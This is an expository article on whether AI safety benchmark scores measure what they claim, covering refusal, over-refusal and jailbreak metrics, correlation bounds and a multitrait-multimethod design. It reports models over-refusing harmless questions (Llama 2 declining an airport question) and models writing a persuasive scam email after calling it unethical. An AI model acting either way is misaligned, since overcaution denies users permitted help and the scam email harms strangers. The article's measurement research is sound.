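# Testing What AI Safety Scores Measure: Construct Validity Beyond Agreement With Older Metrics

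## Safety scores and what validating them means

An AI safety score is a number that summarises how a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, responds to requests that are harmful or look harmful. Some developers publish these scores for their models, and researchers use them to compare models and test defences. The scores are usually named after a property, such as refusal or harmfulness, that no one can observe directly. Researchers can observe only the model's replies, so they need an argument that a score based on those replies reflects the property. Psychologists have the same problem when they measure anxiety or intelligence. They call the unobserved property a *construct*, and a score has *construct validity* if it reflects that property.

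People usually defend a new safety score by showing that it ranks models much as an older score does, or that its labels match those of another automatic judge. How much this agreement proves depends on how a safety score is produced and what "valid" means.

### From a prompt to a score

The researcher sends a set of prompts to the *target model*, the model under test, and collects its replies. A *judge* then labels each reply as safe, harmful or a refusal. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for phrases such as "I cannot", a trained classifier or another language model. A rule then combines the labels into one number, often the share of replies with a particular label. The *metric* is this whole procedure, and a *method* is any part of it the researcher could change without changing the construct, such as the judge or the prompt set.

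Four benchmarks come up repeatedly in work on safety scores. *HarmBench* (2024) is a standard set of harmful requests for testing defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for *over-refusal*, or refusing harmless requests, with 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful questions for contrast. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 80,000 automatically generated harmless prompts of this kind, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) averages results from HarmBench, XSTest and three other benchmarks into a single score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning less risk.

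HELM Safety shows how individual ratings become a headline safety score. After the target model replies to a HarmBench request, two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, each rate the reply for harmlessness, and the metric takes the mean of the two ratings. The HarmBench score is the average over all requests, and the headline score is the average over five benchmarks. The headline score can hide large differences between benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists an average of 0.84 for xAI's Grok-4, whose scores include 0.97 on XSTest and 0.40 on HarmBench. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 0.97. HarmBench accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between the two models, which differ by at most 0.08 on any of the other four benchmarks.

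The same benchmark name can also cover different metrics. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, HELM sends each HarmBench request directly to the target model and grades the reply with its own judges, whereas the original evaluation wraps the requests in attack methods and uses a different classifier. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on plain HarmBench requests and then on versions that an automated attack had altered to break refusals. Scores were on average 25.9 percent worse under attack, and the models' ranking changed. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 0.913 to 0.625, while GPT-4o mini fell only from 0.849 to 0.765, which put it ahead of Claude 3 Haiku.

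A single reply can get different labels depending on what a judge is looking for. Röttger and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 2 for good ways of killing time at the airport. The reply began with a refusal to promote harmful or illegal activities, then listed some safe and legal ways to pass the time. Four judges could label it as follows.

| Score | What the judge checks | Label for the airport reply |
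|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Does the reply contain words that decline? | Refusal |
| Over-refusal | Did a harmless request go unanswered? | Partial refusal, which may or may not count |
| Jailbreak success | Did the user get what they asked for? | Success |
| Harmfulness | How much usable harmful content is there? | None |

No jailbreak study would include the airport question, because it is harmless and an *attack success rate* is the share of harmful goals for which a jailbreak worked. But harmful requests can also get mixed replies. Kaiyom and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B acknowledged that an email persuading strangers to send money might be unethical, and then wrote it. A judge that checks for disapproval would count that reply as a refusal, while one that checks for the email would count it as a successful attack, even though both applied their rules correctly.

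### Correlation and reliability

To compare two metrics, researchers score the same *panel* of target models with both and calculate a correlation. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation runs from −1 to 1. It reaches 1 when the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, and it is near 0 when they have no linear relation. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. When there are no ties, Spearman's version for *n* models is

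ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For the nine models that Kaiyom and colleagues tested with and without the attack, the squared differences add up to 28, so ρ = 1 − 168/720, or about 0.77. The attack keeps much of the original order and disturbs some of it.

Cui and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.89, across 32 models, between the share of toxic prompts a model declines and the share of harmless prompts it declines. They interpret this as a trade-off in which most models achieve safety at the expense of over-refusal. That may well be right, but part of the correlation could come from shared procedure, since the same pipeline generated both prompt sets and GPT-4 labelled the replies to both. The two scores also correlate more strongly than HarmBench scores with and without an attack, which is a little awkward because a high score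 is good on one and bad on the other. This comparison shouldn't be given much weight, since the sets of models differ and the HarmBench set has only nine. The multitrait-multimethod design, which crosses several constructs with several methods of measuring them, is meant to separate these possibilities.

*Reliability* is the degree to which a single measurement gives the same result when repeated, for instance with other annotators or on another run. It is distinct from agreement between metrics. Classical test theory, the standard statistical treatment, splits an observed score *X* into *T*, the average over infinitely many repetitions of the procedure, and *E*, the chance error on this occasion. Reliability is then Var(T)/Var(X), the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in *T* rather than chance error.

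Nothing in this formula connects *T* with the construct. *T* is whatever the procedure picks up consistently. If a metric gives the same models higher scores every time for a reason unrelated to the construct, that advantage is part of *T* and raises the reliability.

XSTest shows that very reliable labels can still leave open what a score should count. Two annotators from the research team read the replies to each prompt, and they agreed on 93.8 to 98.4 percent of cases, depending on the model. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is complete, was between 0.89 and 0.97. Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), fully refused 38 percent of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6 percent. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 38 percent if only full refusals count and 59.6 percent if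 partial refusals count too, and both figures rest on equally reliable labels.

A keyword rule is more reliable still, since it always gives the same reply the same label, but it would also call the airport reply a refusal every time. If some developers train their models to open with an apology and others do not, the rule will consistently rank the models by whether they apologize.

### Four accounts of validity

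Three American professional bodies for education and psychology publish the *Standards* that testing specialists follow. The *Standards* define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, describes this definition as a consensus, but theorists disagree about what the evidence has to establish.

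In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) described a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is reflected in test performance. A construct gets its meaning from the laws that link it to other constructs and to observations. They called this system of laws a nomological network. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking whether they hold.

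Their example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing of a failed exam. The correlation is a fact, but claiming that it shows the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. The investigator then finds that the test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and that patients with a diagnosed anxiety state score highest. The test has negligible correlations with social class, vocational aim and values. The first three findings support the anxiety interpretation, and the negligible correlations make the ambition interpretation hard to defend.

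By this standard, the proponent of a refusal score would have to set out expected relations beforehand. The score should rise when training teaches a model to decline harmful requests and fall when training removes that behaviour. It should have little to do with the length or politeness of replies. Cronbach and Meehl wanted an estimate of how valid a test is, rather than a yes or no. They reasoned that if creativity is theoretically independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test, then at least 16 percent (0.40 squared) of the reliable variance in the creativity test is irrelevant to creativity. The same calculation would apply to a refusal score that correlated 0.40 with reply length, provided length is irrelevant to refusal.

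Cronbach and Meehl point out that people who define a construct differently cannot share a validation. For example, evidence that a test measures aggressiveness in one sense will not convince someone who uses the word in another. Two users who disagree about whether partial refusals count as refusals have the same problem.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, treats validity as a single evaluative judgment about the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. Every kind of evidence feeds into that judgment. He names two general threats to validity. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test is too narrow and misses parts of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something other than the construct affects the scores. Messick specifies that this variance is reliable,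 so repeating a test will not expose it.

Each of Messick's six aspects of validity can be put as a question about a refusal score. Do the prompts cover the range of harmful requests (content)? Does the model decline because it detects the harm or because it reacts to a trigger word (substantive)? Does it make sense to average results on fraud prompts with results on weapons prompts (structural)? Would the result hold for other prompts and other judges (generalizability)? Does the score correlate with the measures it should, and only those (external)? What are the consequences of using it (consequential)? Messick counts a bad consequence against validity only if it stems from construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance, which is a narrower position than critics sometimes suppose. Suppose developers try to raise a refusal score and their models begin to refuse harmless questions.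 If the score rewarded those models because its prompts included nothing harmless, the damage is evidence of construct underrepresentation.

**An argument for a particular use.** Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, made validation more manageable by asking for a written argument that sets out each step from a score to a decision. Messick recounts Kane's example of a placement test that assigns students to either remedial algebra or calculus. That use rests on seven assumptions, each of which needs support.

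Suppose a company wants to release any model that declines at least 95 percent of harmful test requests. It has to assume that the judge labelled the replies correctly, that the prompts represent the many others it could have used, that models treat real users as they treat test prompts, and that 95 percent is good enough. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the score doesn't justify release. The same score might still be good enough for comparing two versions of one model, which requires neither the assumption about real users nor the threshold. Kaiyom and colleagues set a similar limit on HELM Safety, writing that it can help identify ways in which models are unsafe but cannot designate a model as safe.

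Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that validity theory had moved away from its subject. On their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Research on validity should therefore study how the attribute produces the score, rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes.

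Under this definition, the proponent of a refusal score would have to show that target models have a tendency to decline harmful requests, and that changing this tendency changes the score. If a model instead has separate, unconnected habits of declining requests about drugs, weapons and swear words, there is no single attribute for the score to measure, and the score is not valid, whatever it correlates with. The definition's weakness is that it leaves out how scores are used, so a refusal score could meet it and still be a poor basis for deciding to release a model.

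The disagreement has practical effects, because most of the evidence on safety scores consists of correlations. Cronbach and Meehl treat correlations as central to validation, while Borsboom and colleagues would treat them as clues at best. Experiments are useful evidence on either view. Cronbach and Meehl considered a retest after a deliberate intervention more powerful than a simple retest, and gave coaching as an example. If coaching improves a pupil's test results but not the pupil's work at school, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Researchers can check a refusal score in the same way, by training a model to refuse prompts like those in the test and then seeing whether it also declines other kinds of harmful requests.

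### How often benchmark authors check

Few benchmarks come with evidence of this sort. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. They found that 78.2 percent of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 percent of the definitions concerned something contested, such as the reviewers' example of "harmlessness". Only 53.4 percent offered any evidence of construct validity, a low bar that an author could meet by suggesting that the design captured users' intentions better. To put their results in context, 35.2 percent compared them with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

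The review's codebook has no entry for comparisons with benchmarks of *different* phenomena, so we can't learn from it how many authors checked that their score was distinct from something else. The percentages are also less precise than their decimals suggest. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524, well below what the XSTest annotators achieved. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

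Only 8.1 percent of those benchmarks dealt with alignment, the category closest to safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81 percent (170) test only for risks that the designers defined in advance, typically with fixed prompts, and 68 percent (143) use only exchanges of a single prompt and reply. In Messick's terms, such benchmarks underrepresent safety, at least when their scores are presented as measuring safety in general. This criticism applies less to a benchmark that is presented only as a measure of whether models refuse the kind of prompt it contains.

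Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79 percent) have a pass or fail rate as their main or only result. Such a rate gives the same weight to a rude message as to working instructions for a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those include a principled reason for the degrees used. Yu and colleagues say their exact counts are indicative, but the proportions are lopsided enough that modest coding errors would not change the overall pattern.

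They also describe safety scores as proxies of proxies, because designers first turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts and then turn the replies into numbers. Only 79 of the benchmarks (38 percent) tie their definitions or proxies to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Many report how much their scores vary, which bears on precision, the stability of repeated measurements. Accuracy is closeness to the true value, and Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks typically use another automatic labeller or a language-model judge as a substitute for that value.

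## Why agreement with an older metric is not enough

Researchers usually argue that a new metric measures a property because it ranks models in much the same order as an older metric already accepted as a measure of that property. This argument is a reasonable place to start, but Cronbach and Meehl accepted a correlation with an existing scale as evidence for their anxiety test only alongside other checks.

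*YourBench* (2025) introduces a tool that writes test questions from documents a user supplies. To check the tool, its developers used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to rebuild seven subject tests from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and gave eight models both versions. The models' average scores fell in the same order on both, a Spearman correlation of 1.00, which the paper describes as confirming validity. The paper counts seven data points for this correlation, despite the eight models. Even with seven, two random orderings would match only once in 5,040 tries on average, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, the rank correlation across the 56 combinations of a model and a subject was only 0.30, so the 1.00 is little assurance to a user who wants a test of anatomy in particular.

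Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) used the same reasoning to choose a reference in *SSP-Bench*. Their system generates fresh prompts for testing safety, over-refusal, privacy and hallucination, and they wanted to compare its rankings with an existing leaderboard they could trust. One candidate, aiXamine, agreed with HELM Safety on the 14 models both cover, with Spearman correlations of 0.72 to 0.84. They adopted aiXamine, which also covered all four areas and the newest models.

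### Correlation does not pass along a chain

The argument assumes that a metric which correlates with a good metric must itself be good. Let *a* be the correlation between the new metric and the old one, and *b* the correlation between the old metric and the construct. The correlation *r* between the new metric and the construct can then lie anywhere in this range:

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ r ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

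If *a* is 0.80 and *b* is 0.70, *r* can be as low as 0.13 or as high as 0.99.

The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* gives a short proof of these limits. If all three variables are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the new metric equals *a* times the old metric plus a remainder, and the construct equals *b* times the old metric plus a different remainder. Both remainders are uncorrelated with the old metric. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging therefore gives *ab* plus the square-root term times the correlation between the remainders. That correlation can take any value from −1 to 1, which produces the two limits.

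The new metric's remainder is whatever it measures that the old metric does not, and the construct's remainder is whatever the old metric misses. Suppose an old refusal score uses only blunt requests. Two new scores could each correlate 0.80 with it, even if one adds disguised requests, which is a useful change, and the other gives extra credit for long apologies, which is not.

*Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) shows how strong the two known correlations must be to guarantee a given level for the third. Even a positive *r* is guaranteed only if *a*² + *b*² exceeds 1. If the new and old metrics correlate at 0.80, the old metric must correlate with the construct at about 0.92 to guarantee that *r* is at least 0.50.

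The extremes are unlikely, though, if nothing else is known. The LessWrong post also proves that *r* averages *ab* over all the ways three variables could have the two given correlations. Here that average is 0.56, so agreement with a good older metric is still evidence, but weaker evidence than the 0.80 suggests. Researchers usually know something else about the two metrics, however, for instance that both use the same judge.

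### Shared methods and untested references

A *loading* is a number that says how strongly a score depends on some underlying dimension. Imagine two metrics that each load 0.5 on the construct and 0.7 on a method they have in common:

score = 0.5 × construct + 0.7 × method + noise

Assume that two metrics each load 0.5 on the construct and 0.7 on a shared method, that all the scores have variance 1, that the construct and the method are unrelated, and that each metric has its own independent noise. The metrics then correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.74, with only 0.25 coming from the construct and 0.49 from the method. They would also correlate at 0.74 if they had no method in common and each loaded 0.86 on the construct, or if each loaded 0.86 on the method and did not measure the construct at all. A reader cannot tell from the correlation alone which of these cases applies.

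This matters for safety scores because they depend heavily on the judge. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) collected replies from 13 open models to the prompts of five benchmarks, then rated every reply with each benchmark's scorer, meaning the judge together with its instructions and cut-off. One scorer labelled 97 percent of the replies to its own benchmark's prompts unsafe, while another labelled about 12 percent of the same replies unsafe. Swapping scorers shifted the models' unsafe rates more than swapping prompts did (median standard deviations of 0.155 and 0.099), though this held for only 8 of the 13 models and the team calls the comparison suggestive.

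Agreement between two automatic judges has the same weakness. Deniz and colleagues had a second judge rate their safety replies, found that the two rankings correlated at 0.97, and concluded that their rankings do not depend on the evaluator. The correlation makes it unlikely that a quirk of one judge explains the rankings, but the judges would agree just as well if both were too lenient toward replies that sound responsible.

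The older metric may also be untested. Bean and colleagues concluded that many of the benchmarks they reviewed rest on unclear definitions or weak analytical methods, and Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, think that few if any have been properly validated. HELM Safety, the benchmark used to support aiXamine's credibility, is an example. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined the four HELM Safety datasets that might plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. On three of them, nearly every model passes nearly every item, so there is little difference between models to rank them by. On the fourth, HarmBench, a single tendency to refuse poorly explains which models pass which items.

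HELM Safety may still be useful for other purposes, but its agreement with another leaderboard is weak evidence that either one measures the construct. Its lowest reported correlation with aiXamine is 0.72. Even if HELM Safety correlated 0.70 with the construct, which is a generous assumption, the bound would allow aiXamine's own correlation with the construct to be anything from 0.01 to 1.00.

### Benchmark agreement testing

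The correlation between two metrics is less stable than it looks. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) call the practice of validating one benchmark against another *benchmark agreement testing*. They collected results for over 200 models on more than 40 benchmarks, mostly of general ability, and varied the testing choices that researchers tend to leave unexplained. Their main statistic was Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

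The correlation between Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, and MT-Bench, which uses a language-model judge, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models were compared. The choice of reference also made a large difference. A third benchmark, Alpaca v2, correlated 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but 0.57 with MT-Bench, although either would have seemed a suitable reference. Pearson correlations were about 0.2 higher than Kendall's for the same data, yet one earlier study had applied a cut-off of 0.8 to both. Agreement was also lower among models of similar strength, so two benchmarks can agree on which models are strong and which are weak but disagree about the few a buyer is choosing between.

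Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range, and comparing the new benchmark with an average of several suitable references. They also recommend reporting agreement separately for closely and widely spaced models, and judging whether a correlation is high or low against the correlations other benchmarks achieve with the same reference. Together, three of these changes (more models, an averaged reference and a relative cut-off) reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. That makes agreement tests more repeatable, but it doesn't remove the effects of a shared method. Averaging cancels the reference benchmarks' individual quirks, but if they all use similar judges, the average keeps any bias those judges share.

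The study later appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, as *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*. Some recent papers are stricter than the ones it criticised. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes to a company, set most of its criteria before the benchmark runs. The benchmark's ranking of models had to correlate at least 0.6 with their ranking on real changes, and at least 0.4 after any one model or data source was removed. With 12 models the correlation was 0.92, and the lowest value after removing a model or data source was 0.73. Even so, the 95 percent interval extended down to 0.50. *RSI Arena* (2026) compares benchmarks with human ratings of ten models and notes that, with so few, a Spearman correlation below 0.65 could arise by chance. Ten models, the minimum that Perlitz and colleagues advise, are therefore enough to detect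 only strong agreement.

In safety research, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, 2026) compared benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. Two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ran 12 models on four such benchmarks and found no statistically significant agreement between any two after correcting for multiple comparisons. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo. A new benchmark on which Grok 4.20 did badly would therefore tend to look valid when compared with AgentHarm and invalid when compared with AgentDojo.

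High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about the comparisons people care about. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models under 12 wordings of the judge's instructions. The average tau was 0.89, so two wordings disagreed, on average, about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. But the reversals were concentrated among the four models in the middle, while the safest and least safe models kept their places. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found a similar problem with topics. The average correlation between different benchmarks' rankings of models was 0.84 on fraud but only 0.29 on privacy.

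### What high and low agreement can mean

Very high agreement may show that a new metric adds nothing. *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) tests emotional understanding by having models rate how strongly characters in a dialogue feel various emotions. Scores correlated 0.97 with MMLU, which contains no such task. Paech had expected a close link because language models lack many of the influences that separate emotional from general intelligence in people, and took the result as a sign that both tests capture broad intelligence. That interpretation is fair, but it makes the test's name hard to defend on this evidence. MMLU scores account for about 94 percent (0.97 squared) of the variation in EQ-Bench scores. The models tested ranged from OpenAI's tiny early models to GPT-4, so almost any test of competence would have produced a strong correlation.

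Low agreement is also hard to interpret. When Deniz and colleagues compared their new safety ranking with that of aiXamine, a leaderboard they had chosen as trustworthy, Kendall's tau was −0.016. They traced the disagreement to aiXamine's score, which averages seven tests of whether models refuse harmful prompts with two tests of whether their output contains harmful language. Models that often refused produced little text for the language tests to score, which lowered their results. Using only the seven refusal tests raised tau to 0.670.

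This diagnosis may be right, since it names a mechanism, but the check on HELM Safety is unconvincing. On the ten models that both benchmarks cover, tau with the new score was 0.600 for HELM's full average and 0.511 for its refusal-only average. If mixing constructs caused the disagreement, removing the non-refusal tests should have raised tau. The new benchmark could also be partly responsible, because its selection procedure favours prompts on which models differ. Deniz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from disagreement alone whether the cause is the models' behaviour or the way a benchmark was built.

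A better metric may even be unable to agree closely with a poor one. If an old metric correlates 0.50 with the construct and a new one correlates 0.95, the chain bound limits the correlation between the two metrics to about 0.75. A reviewer who required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the old metric would reject the better one.

Noise can also lower agreement. In classical test theory, if two metrics' chance errors are independent, their observed correlation equals the correlation between their error-free scores multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two metrics that measure exactly the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.70, will correlate at only 0.70. Perlitz and colleagues therefore want agreement tests to account for reliability. They also point out that authors use high agreement to show that a benchmark is valid and low agreement to show that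 it measures something new. An author who chooses between these arguments after seeing the result can defend almost any benchmark, which is a good reason to state the expected correlation in advance.

### When agreement is the right test

Agreement with an older metric is the right evidence when researchers have already validated that metric for the same use and want a substitute that takes less time or compute, such as a shortened safety test or a small judge model that replaces a larger one. The substitute only has to predict the result the original would have given. It can share prompts with the original because it is meant to be redundant.

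The chain bound still applies, so the substitute has to agree very closely with the original. Suppose the original correlates 0.70 with the construct. A substitute that correlates 0.95 with the original could correlate anywhere from 0.44 to 0.89 with the construct. At 0.99, the range narrows to 0.59 to 0.79, which is close enough to the original's 0.70 for many purposes.

A new metric can correlate perfectly with an older one and still be unsuitable for the same use, because correlation ignores the level of the scores. The YourBench questions, for example, kept the models in the same order as the MMLU questions but were harder. That difference doesn't matter for ranking models, but it does matter when a decision depends on a fixed threshold. If a company releases any model that declines at least 95 percent of harmful requests, a substitute that scores every model five points lower will correlate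 perfectly with the original and still change which models the company releases.

A validation may also no longer apply after one component of an evaluator changes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) discusses StrongREJECT, a jailbreak evaluator made up of grading instructions and a language model that applies them. If a researcher keeps the instructions but replaces the model, evidence that the original evaluator is accurate and stable does not automatically apply to the new version.

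### Human labels as the reference

Human labels avoid some of these problems. A person can see whether a reply declines a request, so for a label that narrow, a careful human reading nearly defines the right answer. Human labels are also expensive, so a judge that reproduces them is useful even if it adds no new information.

Deniz and colleagues had two annotators check 200 of their safety items, and the annotators and the automatic label all agreed on 93.5 percent of them. This is good evidence that the labels are right, but it does not show that the prompts represent harmful requests in general or that a model's score reflects one stable tendency.

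Agreement between people and automatic judges may also reflect shared method, because both read the same replies and may react to the same irrelevant features. Even good agreement on ordinary replies doesn't rule out a fault that those replies seldom expose. For example, a judge can match people well and still change its verdict when a reply opens with an apology.

Human labels need a definition as much as any metric does. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) examines six automatic evaluators and notes that their designers defined a successful jailbreak differently and validated the evaluators under different conditions. Annotators follow written instructions, so a judge that agrees with them has matched only the definition in those instructions. If the instructions count any disapproving reply as a refusal, a judge can agree perfectly with the annotators and still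 miss a fraudulent email that follows the disapproval. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because the instructions may be unclear or the annotators may lack the expertise to tell whether a chemical recipe would work.

The choice of statistic also matters. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that a judge can match its reference's attack success rate while labeling individual replies differently. Suppose people find 30 successful attacks among 100 replies, and a judge also finds 30, but only 10 of them are the same. Both success rates are 30 percent, yet the labels differ on 40 replies, and chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) is about 0.05, barely better than chance. Comparing labels reply by reply exposes this error, but only for the kinds of reply in the sample. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend rechecking judges against the output of current models, whose longer explanations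 and partial compliance may differ from the replies first used to validate the judge.

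## The multitrait-multimethod design, worked on safety scores

A single correlation between two metrics cannot show whether they agree because they measure the same construct or because they share a method. Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a way to distinguish these causes in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A researcher picks several constructs, scores each by several methods, and correlates every score with every other. Campbell and Fiske called the constructs traits, so the table of correlations is called a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

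Campbell and Fiske looked for two kinds of validity. *Convergent validity* means that different methods of measuring the same construct agree. *Discriminant validity* means that measures of different constructs agree no more than the real relation between the constructs explains. Researchers at the time usually rejected a test because it agreed too little with other tests. Campbell and Fiske argued that too much agreement could be just as damaging, since anyone who proposes a new construct assumes that it differs from those already in use.

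Complete matrices were rare in 1959. Most researchers published either the agreement between two methods for one trait or the correlations among several traits measured the same way. Researchers who study safety scores tend to do something similar. A correlation between a new refusal metric and an older one covers a single construct. Cui and colleagues' correlation between declining toxic prompts and declining harmless ones covers two constructs but only one method. To test whether the trade-off they describe holds when the methods differ, one would have to score the toxic prompts one way and the harmless prompts another.

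### The cells and the four criteria

The matrix has four kinds of cell, which differ in what the two scores have in common.

| What the two scores share | Campbell and Fiske's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct and method | Monotrait-monomethod (reliability) | A judge's refusal scores on two runs |
| Construct only | Monotrait-heteromethod (validity) | Refusal according to a judge and according to people |
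| Method only | Heterotrait-monomethod | Refusal and harmlessness, both according to a judge |
| Neither | Heterotrait-heteromethod | Refusal according to a judge, harmlessness according to people |

One of Campbell and Fiske's examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey. Classmates rated each child's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but their ratings of each trait correlated with the test scores for that trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. The full matrix suggests that classmates had a general opinion of each child and applied it to every question. With only the ratings, readers might have concluded that courteous children are also honest and poised.

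Campbell and Fiske read a matrix by four criteria:

1. Scores for the same construct from different methods should correlate significantly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of those correlations should be higher than the correlations between scores that share neither construct nor method.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method.
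4. The constructs should be related in the same pattern whichever methods a researcher uses.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity and the rest concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske thought the comparison with scores that share neither trait nor method was almost too obvious to state, yet they found that published tests often failed it. They expected most measures of individual differences to fail the comparison with scores that share only a method. Some later accounts divide the criteria differently. Marsh et al., for example, extend the framework and count five guidelines.

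### Three safety constructs, three methods

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether refusal of plain harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks and harmlessness of reply content are separate properties of a model. The researcher scores each with a keyword rule, a language-model judge and trained human raters, and a higher score always means a safer model.

| | Keyword rule | Language-model judge | Trained human raters |
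|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of plain harmful requests | Share of replies with a refusal phrase | Share the judge labels as declining | Share the raters label as declining |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | The same, for requests inside an attack | The same, for requests inside an attack | The same, for requests inside an attack |
| Harmlessness of reply content | Share of answers with no term from a danger list | Mean harmlessness rating of answers | Mean harmlessness rating of answers |

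Nine scores have 36 pairwise correlations. Nine of these are between scores for the same construct from different methods, nine are between scores for different constructs from the same method, and 18 are between scores that differ in both construct and method.

The numbers that follow are invented. Each score is a weighted sum,

score = *c* × construct + *m* × method + noise,

in which *c* is the loading on the construct and *m* the loading on the method. Every score, construct and method has a variance of 1. The three constructs correlate with each other at 0.4, the methods are independent of each other and of the constructs, and every score has its own noise. The expected correlations are then:

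- *c*² for the same construct and different methods
- 0.4*c*² + *m*² for different constructs and the same method
- 0.4*c*² for different constructs and different methods

The metrics are construct-heavy in one case (*c* = 0.8, *m* = 0.4) and method-heavy in the other (*c* = 0.5, *m* = 0.8).

| Invented values | Construct-heavy | Method-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (*c*² + *m*²) | 0.80 | 0.89 |
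| Same construct, different methods | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Different constructs, same method | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Different constructs, different methods | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Do methods agree on a construct? | Yes | Weakly |
| Is that agreement higher than between scores with nothing in common? | Yes, 0.64 against 0.26 | Yes, 0.25 against 0.10 |
| Is it higher than between constructs with a shared method? | Yes, 0.64 against 0.42 | No, 0.25 against 0.74 |
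| Is the pattern among constructs the same throughout? | Yes, but trivially | Yes, but trivially |

The metrics that depend more on method are more reliable, because a method's influence is the same on every run. They would also mislead a researcher who had only the language-model judge. That researcher would find a correlation of 0.74 between refusal and jailbreak resistance and might well conclude that the two are nearly the same property, even though the constructs correlate at only 0.4.

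Campbell and Fiske estimated a method's effect by how much the correlation between two scores rises when they share that method. Here the rise is 0.16 for the construct-heavy metrics and 0.64 for the method-heavy ones, exactly *m*² in each case. Real data are never this regular, because methods differ in strength and may affect some constructs more than others. Statisticians have since developed models that estimate the construct and method loadings from the whole matrix.

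Comparing the patterns is trivial here because all three constructs correlate equally. Suppose instead that refusal correlates 0.6 with jailbreak resistance and 0.4 with harmlessness, and that jailbreak resistance correlates 0.2 with harmlessness. The method-heavy metrics then correlate at 0.79, 0.74 and 0.69 when they share a method and at 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 when they do not. The order is the same in both cases, so even these metrics would pass with perfect data, although noise would hide gaps of 0.05 in any realistic panel. A method that affects the constructs unevenly could change the order. The keyword rule is a likely candidate because it matches the same refusal phrases in two rows of the design and dangerous terms in the third.

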